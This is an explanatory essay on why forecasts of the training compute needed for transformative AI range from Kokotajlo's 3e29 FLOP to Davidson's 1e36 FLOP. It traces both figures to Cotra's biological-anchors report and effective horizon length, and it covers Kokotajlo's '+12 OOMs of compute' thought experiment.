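# How much training compute transformative AI needs: the case for 1e29 FLOP, the case for 1e36 FLOP, and why they differ

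## What is being estimated, and where the two numbers come from

One common way to forecast when AI will transform the economy is to work from computing power. A forecaster estimates the training requirement, which is the amount of arithmetic needed to train a system capable of this, then estimates how fast the largest training runs are growing and looks for the year when they will be big enough. Nobody has measured the requirement because nobody has yet trained such a system, and published guesses span thirteen factors of ten.

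In 2023 Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), released a model of how AI progress might unfold. His post introducing it, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, gave his median requirement as 1e36 operations, which he called "pretty large". Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster then working at OpenAI, praised the model in the comments. He had written a story in 2021 about how the next five years would go, and he told readers who wanted the model to match it to lower the requirement to 3e29, his median when he wrote the story, which is about three million times smaller than Davidson's.

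The two men agreed on the method. Kokotajlo had drafted most of the post's description of the framework. Later that year, in *AI Timelines*, a written dialogue between three forecasters, he called this compute-focused approach the best current model of when advanced AI will arrive.

Both numbers go back to a long draft report that Ajeya Cotra, then also at Open Philanthropy, circulated in 2020. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra 2020) used the human brain as its starting point for estimating how much compute training would take. Cotra set out six hypotheses about the requirement and spread her probability over them. Davidson adopted her distribution. Kokotajlo also worked within her framework, but he expected nearly all the training to be on short tasks, with a little on long tasks at the end.

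### FLOP, and why every figure carries a year

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. It differs from FLOP/s, which measures how many operations a chip performs per second. The notation 1e29 means a 1 followed by 29 zeros. An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, so 3e29 and 1e36 are about six and a half orders of magnitude apart.

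An Nvidia H100 chip has a peak speed of roughly 1e15 operations per second, or about 3e22 operations per year. Ten million such chips running at that speed for a year would perform about 3e29 operations. Reaching 1e36 in the same time would take about thirty trillion chips.

Davidson's 1e36 FLOP is the requirement with 2020 algorithms, and his forecast does not depend on a company doing a training run of 1e36 physical FLOP. The requirement falls as researchers find ways to get the same performance from less computation, so it means very little without a base year. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson 2023), the full report behind the post, accounts for this change using effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the quality of the software. As an illustration, Davidson suggests that one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software.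 A 2025 training run of 1e26 physical FLOP would then count as 1e27 "2020 FLOP", which is the number to compare with the requirement.

Davidson also uses "with 2020 algorithms" loosely, to mean that experts in 2020 could have trained the system if they had been given that much computation and two to five years to experiment with it and design a training run. Cotra makes the same allowance. The estimates therefore include a good deal of tinkering, but not the progress that researchers would make after those few years.

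Davidson's materials differ slightly on the base year. The post gives 1e36 FLOP for 2020 algorithms, while the results page on the model's website gives about 1e36 for 2022 algorithms. He estimates that software efficiency doubles about once a year, which would make the discrepancy a factor of four. That matters when converting a recent training run into base-year terms, but it is far too small to matter in a dispute over a factor of three million.

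### How large real training runs have been

GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that was the state of the art when Cotra wrote, is a good lower reference point because its training compute is easy to calculate. It has 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, or pieces of text. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, for a total of about 3e23 FLOP. Scott Alexander rounds this down to 1e23 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten retrospective on Cotra's report.

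Most figures for later models come from outside the companies that trained them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI progress, estimates that Google's PaLM (2022) took about 2.5e24 FLOP and GPT-4 (2023) about 2e25. Its largest published estimate for any model is about 5e26, for xAI's Grok 4 (2025). The biggest training runs grew by a little over three orders of magnitude in the five years to 2025.

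3e29 FLOP is 600 times Grok 4's training compute, and 1e36 FLOP is two billion times it. But these ratios compare the physical FLOP used to train Grok 4 with estimates in 2020 FLOP, which assume 2020 algorithms, so they overstate the remaining gap by however much algorithms have improved since then.

### Effective horizon length

Most of the gap between the two numbers depends on a quantity that Cotra named the effective horizon length. This is how much data a model must process, on average, before anyone can tell whether a small change made in training improved the model or made it worse. Cotra measures it in subjective seconds. One subjective second is the time a model takes to process what a human would process in a second. A language model processes three or four words of text in one subjective second.

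Habryka contrasts balancing a broom upright with running a company. Someone balancing a broom finds out in less than a second whether a hand movement helped, so a model learning to do it can collect a useful training signal for every second it runs. Someone running a company may wait months or a year to find out whether a decision was good, so a model learning to do that might have to run for a subjective year to collect one signal.

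A year contains about thirty million seconds. If both skills took the same number of signals to learn, the company would take about thirty million times as much compute to learn as the broom, a wider gap than that between 3e29 and 1e36. Cotra's figures are also sensitive to the horizon. For a model somewhat larger than the brain, her median requirement is 1e31 FLOP if the typical horizon is about half a minute, 3e34 if it is about nine hours, and 1e38 if it is about a year. The comparison between the company and the broom depends heavily on the assumption that both take the same number of signals to learn, which Kokotajlo rejects.

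Cotra's horizon is different from the newer "time horizon" that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, uses to measure what a finished model can do. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, that a model completes at a stated success rate. *Beyond The Last Horizon*, a 2025 post from AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI, gives a minute for GPT-4 and fifteen minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both on coding tasks at 80% success. Cotra's horizon describes a training problem and helps determine how much compute the training needs. A model can therefore learn almost entirely from predicting the next word, where Cotra's horizon can be as short as a single token, and still complete tasks that take a person several hours.

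Astral Codex Ten conflates the two meanings of "horizon" when it declares Cotra's hypothesis of horizons in seconds "ruled out" because current models can already do most tasks that take humans seconds. That doesn't follow, because her short-horizon hypothesis was about how developers could train a transformative model. A model that handles long tasks after mostly short-horizon training would be evidence for it. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, notes that Cotra's definition differs from its own, which derives from work by the researcher Richard Ngo.

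### A requirement for what?

The target system also differs between sources. Cotra asks about a single model whose effects would speed up economic growth about tenfold. Had someone trained it in 2020, the world economy would have doubled by about 2024. She thinks a model could do this either by automating a wide range of jobs or by accelerating research so much that another technology, arriving a couple of years later, raised growth. Holden Karnofsky's summary for lay readers, Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI*, redefines the target as AI that can automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology.

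Davidson's endpoint is AI that can "readily" perform all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, either as one system or as many working together. By cognitive tasks he means anything that a person could do remotely or that happens in the brain, so the thinking part of a plumber's job counts. "Readily" means that organisations could make the necessary changes to their workflows within a year and would find it profitable to do so. This standard is demanding and seems different from Cotra's, since growth might rise tenfold while AI was still bad at a few cognitive tasks. Davidson acknowledges the difference but still applies Cotra's distribution to his own endpoint.

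The 2023 dialogue used a third endpoint, the year in which AI systems could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. This excludes physical work such as plumbing and allows for a few remote jobs that AI can't do. Kokotajlo's median forecast was four years away, Cotra's was thirteen, and Ege Erdil, then at Epoch, had a median of forty.

The choice of endpoint could explain much of the gap between the two estimates. Davidson's best guess is that AI able to perform only 20% of cognitive tasks (weighted by economic value) would take 10,000 times less effective compute than AI able to perform all of them. If the more capable system needs 1e36 FLOP, the weaker one would need 1e32, so choosing the weaker endpoint can remove four of the six and a half orders of magnitude.

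But a difference in endpoints probably does not explain this disagreement. Kokotajlo offered 3e29 for the same setting in the same model, the setting for AI that can do everything. In the dialogue, he and Cotra answered an identical question about remote jobs, and he still placed his requirement "a few OOMs lower" than hers. Cotra did say that she suspected him of generally preferring a weaker endpoint, and that a shared question might not entirely remove the effect. That seems fair, but the effect seems unlikely to account for a factor of a million.

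### The published estimates

The table gives the main figures. Of Cotra's six hypotheses, the lifetime hypothesis sets training compute equal to what one brain computes while growing up, and the evolution hypothesis sets it equal to what all nervous systems have computed since the first neurons. The three horizon hypotheses assume a model of roughly brain scale, and the genome hypothesis assumes long horizons but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. All the values in the table are medians except Davidson's alternative case, which he included to show how a lower requirement would change his results.

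| Estimate | Year | Training requirement (FLOP) | Algorithms of | Endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, lifetime | 2020 | 1e28 | 2020 | Economic growth about ten times faster |
| Cotra, short horizon | 2020 | 1e31 | 2020 | As above |
| Cotra, genome | 2020 | 3e33 | 2020 | As above |
| Cotra, medium horizon | 2020 | 3e34 | 2020 | As above |
| Cotra, long horizon | 2020 | 1e38 | 2020 | As above |
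| Cotra, evolution | 2020 | 1e41 | 2020 | As above |
| Kokotajlo, reply to Davidson | 2023 (held in 2021) | 3e29 | 2020 | Entered in Davidson's model: all cognitive tasks |
| Davidson, median | 2023 | 1e36 | 2020 (results page: 2022) | AI that can readily perform all cognitive tasks |
| Davidson, alternative case | 2023 | 1e31 | 2020 | As above |

The values above are from Cotra's own text. Other sources may give slightly different ones. For instance, Epoch AI's 2022 summary of the report gives 1e32 for the short horizon and 1e37 for the long.

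Both sides' numbers fall within Cotra's range. Kokotajlo's 3e29 lies between the medians of her lifetime and short-horizon hypotheses, to which she gave probabilities of 5% and 20%. Davidson's 1e36 lies between the medians of her medium-horizon hypothesis, which she thought most likely at 30%, and her long-horizon hypothesis, at 15%. She also assigned 10% to the possibility that even the evolution figure is too low. Someone could therefore accept all her hypotheses, give more weight to those that require less compute, and arrive close to Kokotajlo's number.

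It is hard to say how common that view was in 2023. In the LessWrong discussion of *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, one commenter, who had no survey to draw on, guessed that the middle 70% of AI safety researchers would give estimates within two orders of magnitude of 1e31. If the guess was right, 3e29 was towards the low end of that range, and 1e36 was a thousand times above the high end.

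## The case for about 1e36: a large model trained on long tasks

The case for a very large training requirement does not depend on most work being hard to automate. Cotra thought in 2020 that models with short horizons, built with methods much like those already in use, could probably automate more than 5% of paid work, or at least make it far more efficient. In one of her examples, customer service, a developer would train a language model on a large body of internet text, fine-tune it to predict what human representatives say in recorded calls, and then improve it with ratings from customers or supervisors. Calls often last only a few minutes, and she expected the effective horizon to be even shorter, because much of what the model has to learn is how to write sensible English, and it gets feedback on that with almost every word.

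She expected the same of routine coding, booking appointments, finding citations and some repetitive factory work. Each consists of short, similar tasks, so a developer can collect examples or build a simulation in advance. She thought that making the economy grow ten times faster would also require a model to handle work that its training data didn't fully represent.

### Learning as efficiently as a person

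Cotra argues that both of her routes to faster growth, automating a wide range of jobs and accelerating research, would require a model to keep learning after training. A model that could do almost any worker's job would have to learn a new one about as quickly as a new employee would. A model that does research would have to master a complicated field and absorb new ideas with very little help, since human researchers couldn't keep up. She concludes that a transformative model would probably need to learn new skills and concepts about as efficiently as a person does.

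The standard training method is much less efficient than that. Developers train neural networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which measures the model's error on a few examples and then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. This takes an enormous amount of data. Professional players of the video games StarCraft and Dota generally train for a few years to reach that level. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft system, trained on 400,000 subjective years of play, and OpenAI's Dota system trained on 7,000. GPT-3's training text would take a person about 3,000 years to read, and Cotra still judged it much less useful than a human in virtually every job that depends on language.

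Her explanation is that people can reason about what new information implies and change their minds in a targeted way, whereas SGD applies the same rule to every example. Researchers had used SGD for decades without making it dramatically more data-efficient, so she thought it unlikely that anyone would soon write a learning rule by hand that came close to human efficiency.

The alternative is meta-learning, in which developers would still use SGD, but to find a model that has its own internal way of learning new things. It doesn't matter much if SGD is slow and wasteful, as long as the resulting model learns quickly. Evolution is a precedent. It took hundreds of millions of years to produce the human brain, which can learn to drive a car in a few weeks.

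The evidence available in 2020 supports this part of the argument fairly strongly, but some kinds of work offer a way around it. A company only has to train a model for a job once, and can then run many copies. If millions of people do roughly the same job, it may be worth training a model for thousands of subjective years, even though a human trainee would need far less time. This doesn't help much with research, which aims to learn things nobody knows yet, or with jobs that change from month to month.

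### From evolution to horizons of months or years

How much compute meta-learning requires depends on how long it takes to find out whether a small change has made the model a better learner. To judge this, Cotra looks to evolution. Bees, mice, octopuses and crows can all learn tricks that their ancestors had no use for, and dogs learn over months to guide blind people, herd sheep or find drugs. She infers that natural selection acted on the ability to learn over hundreds of millions of generations, shaping the brain's architecture, its systems of motivation and attention, and how it develops in childhood.

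Natural selection acts through survival and reproduction, so it provides feedback roughly once a generation. Cotra estimated that the average generation lasted several months or years over the relevant part of evolutionary history. If SGD has to do what natural selection did, determining which of two similar models learns better might also take months or years of subjective time. She called this a "naive" default. She thought meta-learning was the most likely reason for a long horizon, but that other mental abilities evolution selected for might have long horizons too.

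This is a different claim from her evolution hypothesis, because here she uses evolution only to estimate the horizon.

The most doubtful step in the argument is inferring horizon length from generation length. Natural selection got feedback once per generation, but a developer may be able to get it sooner. For example, a developer can test how well a model learns games by giving it an unfamiliar one and looking at the score.

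Cotra makes a similar estimate of the cost of training a model to learn a new video game as fast as a person can. People need several hours to get good at a new game, so she sets the horizon at one subjective hour. She assumes a model between a bee's brain and a mouse's brain in size, with 3 billion parameters and 1e11 FLOP per subjective second. Training it would take about 2e25 FLOP, or $200 million at a price per FLOP that she considers optimistic for 2020. (The printed sum has 1e11 where the parameter count should go, but the result is correct for 3 billion parameters.) Given that cost, and because the model wouldn't have been particularly valuable, she was not surprised that nobody had trained one.

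In this example, the horizon depends on how long the skill takes to learn, not on generation length. If that is the right way to set the horizon, months or years make sense for skills that take people that long to learn, such as a profession, but are much too long for most others. Cotra accepted that the true horizon could be far shorter than her default and listed several techniques that might shorten it, including human feedback and transfer from short tasks.

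But the case for a large requirement can hold even if most training tasks are much shorter, because each long task takes so much compute that a few of them can account for most of the total. Suppose that 99% of a model's training signals come from tasks that last a second, and only 1% from tasks that last a year. The average horizon is then about three and a half days, and almost all the compute goes to the year-long tasks. To bring the average down to 1,000 seconds, the top of Cotra's short-horizon range, the developer could use only one year-long task in every 30,000.

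She began her investigation most sympathetic to the view that long tasks would dominate and ended very uncertain. Much of the disagreement about timelines among the people she talked to seemed to her to come from their intuitions about this question.

### The formula

Cotra estimates the training compute by multiplying how much computation the model does per subjective second, how many subjective seconds it must run to get one training signal, and how many signals it needs.

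Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^0.8

- F is the computation the model performs per subjective second. Her central value is 1e16 FLOP, about ten times her estimate for the human brain.
- H is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds.
- P is the number of parameters. Her central value is 3e14, which she gets from F by assuming that the model's ratio of computation to parameters resembles that of existing networks.
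- K is a constant of about 1,700, which together with the exponent of 0.8 describes how the amount of training data grows with the size of the model.

The number of signals is K × P^0.8, so a model with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many signals. For 3e14 parameters, P^0.8 is about 3.8e11, and multiplying by K, which is 1,700, gives 6.5e14 signals, or roughly two per parameter. Each signal requires 1e16 FLOP for every second of the horizon, so the whole training run requires about 6.5e30 FLOP times the horizon in seconds.

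Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and considered values from one second to several years plausible. She divided this range into three parts, each covering a factor of a thousand, and gave every order of magnitude within a part the same probability. The table compares the formula's result at the middle of each part with the median she reported.

| Hypothesis | Range of horizons | Middle of the range | Formula, using central values | Cotra's median |
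|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 2e32 | 1e31 |
| Medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days | 8.8 hours | 2e35 | 3e34 |
| Long horizon | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | 2e38 | 1e38 |

She writes that the long range begins at 8.8 hours, which must be a slip. She puts the middle of the range at a year, so it has to begin at a million seconds, or about 12 days. A range from 8.8 hours to 32 years would have its middle at about two months, overlap with the medium range and cover much more than a factor of a thousand.

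The formula's results are also higher than her medians, by a factor of about twenty for short horizons, seven for medium and two for long. She does not explain the difference where she reports the medians. They come from probability distributions over F, P, K and the exponent, so they needn't match a calculation that uses one central value for each. It is odd, though, that the mismatch shrinks as the horizon grows. With everything else unchanged, a thousandfold longer horizon should raise the requirement a thousandfold, but her medians rise about three-thousandfold at each step. Rounding could account for some of this. These differences are small compared with the gap between 3e29 and 1e36, but they suggest that any single figure from the formula is accurate to an order of magnitude at best.

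The exponent is also open to question. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a later critique, notes that measured exponents often differ a good deal between kinds of data. The most careful measurement for language, from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, is 1. If both versions of the formula are set to agree for a model the size of GPT-3, changing the exponent from 0.8 to 1 makes the requirement for Cotra's brain-scale model only about four times larger.

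The critique's more serious point is that a task's horizon length is very hard to measure in practice. As a sign of this, it suggests that many of the published exponents are wrong, even though world-class teams ran the experiments. Forecasters who can't measure the horizon have to guess it, and in this formula a guess that is a thousand times too long makes the compute requirement a thousand times too large.

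### What a long-horizon training run might look like

Cotra described how developers might train a model on horizons of years. They would put many copies of the same model in a wide variety of rich simulated worlds, where the copies would have to compete and cooperate to collect rewards. Each episode would last several subjective years. Across many episodes, reinforcement learning or an evolutionary algorithm would adjust the model to earn as much reward as possible over a whole episode.

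The idea is to recreate the pressure that may have made humans intelligent. Someone slightly cleverer than their peers could win more allies and outwit more enemies, so everyone else had to become cleverer to keep up. OpenAI had already tried this on a very small scale in a simulated game of hide-and-seek, where two teams of agents developed strategies and counter-strategies that nobody had taught them.

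Developers could also train the model without competition. They could give it much the same kinds of work as in short-horizon training, such as writing text or code, but give feedback much less often. The model might work for a few subjective years on proving a theorem or writing a novel before a person judged the result.

Training of this kind would be impossible at human speed. Cotra imagines those few subjective years passing in perhaps a few hours of real time, so the model would have to think thousands of times faster than a person. At that speed, people could provide only a tiny fraction of the feedback, and the simulation would have to provide the rest.

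With a horizon of one year, 6.5e14 signals amount to 650 trillion subjective years of experience, well over a billion times as much as AlphaStar's training. Developers would also need simulated worlds good enough that an agent which did well in them would do well in the real economy. The formula doesn't cover how to build those worlds, and it counts only the computation that the model itself performs. Cotra expected the simulation to take much less compute to run than the model. That is reasonable for a game of hide-and-seek but less certain for a world in which agents spend years doing science.

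### How Cotra weighed the hypotheses

Long horizons were Cotra's default for meta-learning, but she gave them only half the probability of medium ones.

| Hypothesis | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 5% |
| Short horizon | 20% | 25% |
| Genome | 10% | 35% |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 65% |
| Long horizon | 15% | 80% |
| Evolution | 10% | 90% |
| More than the evolution hypothesis predicts | 10% | 100% |

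She worked mostly from the top down, starting with a 90% probability that the amount of compute in the evolution hypothesis, or less, would be enough with 2020 algorithms. One reason was that neural networks had already learned to recognise objects and control movement with vastly less computation than evolution had used to produce the same abilities. She could see a case for lowering the 90% to 75%, but not to 50%.

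Next she put 80% on the long-horizon hypothesis, or one requiring less compute, being enough. It would fall short only if SGD could not find a transformative model, or if the model had to be far larger than the brain or needed far more data than current trends suggest. She saw no strong reason to be confident of any of these conditions. The hypothesis already makes some pessimistic assumptions, including that developers find no shortcuts for teaching long-horizon skills. She regarded it as a somewhat conservative default.

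The three hypotheses with the lowest medians got a combined 35%, and medium and long horizons got 45%. She favoured medium horizons because the available shortcuts would have to do less to reach them than to reach short ones. If the default horizon for meta-learning is several months, the shortcuts would have to shorten it by two or three orders of magnitude to reach the medium range, and by five or six to reach the short range.

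She made one more adjustment because no company had yet trained a transformative model. AlphaStar took about 1e23 FLOP and cost around $1 million to train. If that much compute, or even a thousand times more, were enough, she would have expected some company to have trained a transformative model already, or at least to have built something with a massive economic impact. So she ruled out requirements below 1e23 FLOP and made those between 1e23 and 1e27 less likely, with the penalty shrinking to zero at 1e27. This removed about 30% of the lifetime hypothesis's probability and 10% of the short-horizon hypothesis's. The adjustment was sensible in 2020, but it doesn't count against Kokotajlo's 3e29, which is 300 times larger than the point where the penalty ends.

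Cotra charts the combined distribution without stating its median, but the weights allow a rough estimate. The running total of the weights reaches 50% halfway through the medium-horizon hypothesis, whose median is 3e34 FLOP. The distributions overlap a good deal, so the combined median could easily be several times higher or lower.

### How Davidson reached 1e36

*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer's assessment of Davidson's model, describes the training requirement as a parameter taken "mostly from Cotra's bio-anchors". Davidson also assumes that the finished system runs on about 1.7e16 FLOP per second, close to Cotra's central value of 1e16. He was evidently picturing the same kind of system as she was, somewhat larger than a human brain.

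Still, 1e36 is around thirty times higher than the rough midpoint of Cotra's weights, and it isn't clear why. His endpoint is more demanding than hers, which might justify the higher figure. *Takeoff speeds report*, the longer document behind his summary, separates what AI can do from its effect on the economy, which regulation or other bottlenecks could limit. His requirement is for what AI can do. But he adopted Cotra's distribution even though their endpoints differ, so this may not have been his reason. A factor of thirty is also small compared with the spread of her distribution, and he may not have thought it worth arguing over.

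With Cotra's central values for everything else, her formula gives 1e36 FLOP when the average horizon is a little under two days. Interpolating between her reported medians instead gives a horizon of about a week. Either way, Davidson's median of 1e36 FLOP doesn't require a model to learn everything from tasks that last months or years. Training would take about the same compute if one signal in 200 came from a year-long task and the rest came from tasks lasting seconds.

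Some evidence from real systems suggests that infrequent feedback increases the compute needed for training. Davidson compared AlphaStar, which plays StarCraft, with GPT-1, an early OpenAI language model. Both have just under 120 million parameters, but AlphaStar took about 2e23 FLOP to train and GPT-1 about 1e19, a difference of roughly four orders of magnitude. A language model gets feedback on every token, while a StarCraft player finds out whether it has won only at the end of the game. The comparison is crude, since DeepMind kept training AlphaStar until it could compete with professionals and OpenAI set no comparable standard for GPT-1. The reviewer nonetheless thought that a gap like this might add to the gap between easy and hard language tasks. In that case, more than eight orders of magnitude could separate the easiest language task from the hardest reinforcement learning task,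 though this would matter only if the economy needed both.

Davidson chose such a high figure because AI was doing so little in 2023. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he put its economic impact at under $100 billion a year. He took this to mean that AI couldn't readily perform even 1% of cognitive tasks, so he expected AI that could perform 20% of them to be a long way off. He also considered an alternative case of 1e31, and the summary that Open Philanthropy published calls the requirement "highly uncertain".

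He made this point in an argument about how fast AI would improve once it was useful, but it also bears on the training requirement. If the full requirement were 3e29 FLOP, then by his gap of 10,000, AI able to perform 20% of tasks would need only 3e25 FLOP, about the size of GPT-4's training run. Anyone who accepted that gap would then have had to believe that a model like GPT-4 could readily do a fifth of the world's cognitive work, which it plainly couldn't. If the full requirement were 1e36 FLOP, the 20% system was still far out of reach, and AI's weak economic impact in 2023 is what one would expect.

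This is a good argument against combining a low requirement with a wide gap, but Kokotajlo suggested reducing the gap too, from 10,000 to 100. He thought a low requirement and a narrow gap probably go together. The 20% system would then need 3e27 FLOP, more than a hundred times GPT-4's physical training compute. So his number was also compatible with the state of AI in 2023, provided that AI would go from modest usefulness to doing everything over a much narrower range of compute.

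The reviewer doubted that the final progress to transformative AI would take as much compute as Davidson supposed. The reviewer distrusted comparisons between brains and neural networks, and also would not have been shocked if a new trick like chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, had led to transformative AI within a few years. Such a jump is hard to represent in Davidson's framework, because he assumes that developers will get there by improving and scaling up current methods, and he models every improvement as a multiplier on compute. Some such tricks arguably belong in the 2020 requirement, since it allows for two to five years of experiment and chain-of-thought prompting arrived in 2022. If so, a requirement based on how developers trained models in 2020 would be too high even for 2020 algorithms.

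## The case for about 1e29: short-task training with a little long-task fine-tuning

Kokotajlo agrees with Cotra that a transformative system would have to do work that takes people days or weeks, but he doubts that developers would need to train it mostly on tasks that long. In the 2023 dialogue that Habryka moderated, he said that a lot of training on short tasks and a little on long ones would work, "after a few years of tinkering maybe". The tinkering doesn't have to raise his estimate, because Open Philanthropy's definition of the requirement already allows for some. He also trusted comparisons with the human brain less than Cotra did.

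### 100 trillion short data points and 100 million long ones

For example, Kokotajlo claimed that if a model were pretrained on 100 trillion data points, predicting what comes next in each one, developers could then "probably get away with merely 100M datapoints of million-second-long tasks, or less". A million seconds is about twelve days.

If each of the 100 trillion short data points lasts one subjective second, pretraining takes 1e14 subjective seconds. The long tasks also take 1e14 seconds, because there are a million times fewer of them and each is a million times longer. Adding them only doubles the training compute. If all the data points lasted a million seconds each, training would take a million times as much compute as pretraining on the short ones.

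Kokotajlo didn't say how big the model would be, so the table gives the training compute for two sizes. One model uses 1e15 FLOP per subjective second, Cotra's estimate for the human brain, and the other uses 1e16, her central value for a transformative model.

| Training data | Subjective seconds | FLOP, brain-sized model | FLOP, Cotra's central model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion short data points | 1e14 | 1e29 | 1e30 |
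| The same, plus 100 million long tasks | 2e14 | 2e29 | 2e30 |
| 100 trillion long tasks | 1e20 | 1e35 | 1e36 |

The example nearly reproduces both sides' estimates. Training a brain-sized model mostly on short tasks takes 2e29 FLOP, and Kokotajlo's median was 3e29. Training Cotra's larger model only on long tasks takes 1e36 FLOP, which is Davidson's median. Model size accounts for a factor of ten in the difference, and the number of long tasks accounts for the rest.

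The 100 trillion figure may be just a round number, but it fits Cotra's framework well. She estimates that a brain-sized model would have about 3e13 parameters, and by her formula such a model needs almost exactly 100 trillion training signals. So Kokotajlo could accept her formula for the amount of data and still disagree about how long each data point has to be.

The figure of 100 million is much harder to justify, and he offered it as a guess. If a model needed 100 billion long tasks, which is still only one for every thousand short data points, training a brain-sized model would take 1e32 FLOP. The number of long tasks a model needs depends on transfer, which is how much of what it learned in pretraining carries over to those tasks.

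Even 100 million long tasks amount to about three million subjective years of experience, and developers would need a way to judge the result of each task. But this is far more manageable than the 650 trillion years that Cotra's formula implies for one-year horizons.

Kokotajlo gave some reasons for his optimism in an earlier exchange about Cotra's report. GPT-3 impressed him because it learned so much from a very short horizon, even though it was small and had seen only text. He also argued that people seem to manage with a short horizon, since their brains adjust perhaps every second or so.

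The other researcher in that exchange replied that horizon length is a property of the task, not of the learning method. This seems right. A brain can change every second without finding out that often whether the changes are improvements, and evolution may already have done the slow part of the learning. The point about GPT-3 is stronger, though in 2021 GPT-3 was still far from being able to run a project for two weeks.

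### What a trillion times more compute could build

Two years before the dialogue, Kokotajlo (2021), in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, fixed the amount of compute and asked what people could build with it. Forecasters usually imagine a system first and ask how much compute it would take.

In his hypothetical, computers become a trillion times faster in 2016, with memory and bandwidth to match, and researchers have until the end of 2020 to use them. Projects like AlphaStar and GPT-3, which took around 1e23 FLOP, get 1e35 instead, and ordinary academic projects get 1e32. He asked how likely someone would be to build transformative AI, which he defined as AI that causes a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. This amounts to asking whether training transformative AI with 2020 ideas takes less than 1e35 FLOP.

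He sketched five projects that might succeed. The first, OmegaStar, is a version of AlphaStar scaled up by seven orders of magnitude to the size of a human brain. It trains on all 30,000 or so games in the Steam store, spending as long on each as AlphaStar spent on StarCraft, and Kokotajlo hoped it would begin to pick up skills that work across games. He estimated that this would take about 1e34 FLOP, which leaves most of the compute budget for predicting text, images and video and talking to billions of people.

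The second, Amp(GPT-7), starts with a language model almost a million times larger than GPT-3, trained on the world's text, audio and video. Users write a library of small functions for it, such as breaking a question into parts or checking a claim, and developers combine these into large "bureaucracies" in which the model calls itself many times. The developers then run 50,000 bureaucracies, keep the best, vary them, and repeat for 50,000 generations.

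The other three depend less on the machine learning of 2020:

- Crystal Nights repeats evolution in a virtual world. Cotra's estimate for this is 1e41 FLOP, so it would have to be a million times more efficient than the original. Kokotajlo suggested starting with large-brained land animals, making big brains cheap to run, and selecting directly for intelligence, as breeders select dogs.
- Skunkworks uses much more detailed engineering simulations, along with an automated search through thousands of designs. Kokotajlo wasn't sure that this would be a big deal.
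- Neuromorph simulates a brain neuron by neuron, using a scan as a rough guide and filling in the rest at random. A simulated year costs about 1e25 FLOP, which leaves enough compute for 100,000 generations of 100,000 brains.

Kokotajlo's answer was 90%. He said it would have been 99% if he hadn't allowed for unknowns and other people's disagreement. He measured Cotra's chart with a ruler and estimated that her distribution gave about 50%.

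If he was right, 1e36 is too high to be anyone's median. But an upper bound of 1e35 is still more than five orders of magnitude above 3e29, so the thought experiment accounts for only part of the difference between 1e36 and 3e29. Kokotajlo suggested updating by keeping the shape of Cotra's distribution below 1e35 and scaling it up to the new total. If that total is 90%, the new median is the amount of compute below which Cotra put about 28% of her probability. Interpolating between the medians of her hypotheses puts that at roughly 1e33, which is well below Davidson's number but still thousands of times above Kokotajlo's.

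### Objections to the thought experiment

In the comments on *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, asked why no one had used Neuromorph to produce something as impressive as a worm if the method could produce something as impressive as a human. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons. By Kokotajlo's figures, simulating a worm for a day, with 100 generations of 100 brains, would take 3e17 FLOP and cost about $3.

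Kokotajlo replied that worms are probably harder to simulate per neuron, because their genes can specify each neuron individually, whereas a human genome is far too small to do that for a human brain. Shah pointed out that even if worms were a hundred times harder, the experiment would cost only $300. He expected Neuromorph to produce gibberish, because the description left many details open, such as how to connect the neurons and feed in information, and trying all the possibilities would quickly use up the compute. Kokotajlo conceded that Neuromorph was the least likely of the five to work, but still gave it a more than 50% chance, which seems much too high given Shah's objection.

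A commenter from the aerospace industry had a similar worry about Skunkworks. Engineers often lack good experimental data, for example on how propellant sloshes in zero gravity, and a bigger simulation doesn't supply it. Kokotajlo basically agreed. He was more hopeful about Crystal Nights, because its world has to be complex but doesn't have to be accurate.

Another commenter found two mistakes in the budget for Amp(GPT-7). Kokotajlo had counted six operations per parameter, which is the figure for training, although running a model takes only two. He had also assumed that each function call would process a single token. Correcting the first mistake cuts the project's compute to a third. But if each call used 100 tokens, the evolutionary search would take about 5e36 FLOP, or fifty times the whole budget. Developers could run a smaller search, but the example gives no reason to think that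 any particular number of generations is enough.

This is a general weakness of the post, which describes each project's inputs in detail but leaves readers to imagine the results. When a reviewer raised this, Kokotajlo admitted it. He said he could have argued from scaling laws, which describe how performance improves with model size and data, but had lacked the time and was also wary of publishing detailed designs for powerful AI.

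He later listed some ways he might be wrong, the most important being that the scaling laws might break. He gave this perhaps a 20% chance of happening within the next six orders of magnitude, and thought that Amp(GPT-7) and OmegaStar would then probably fail. The five projects are therefore not independent chances of success, since a break in the scaling laws could make the two strongest candidates fail together.

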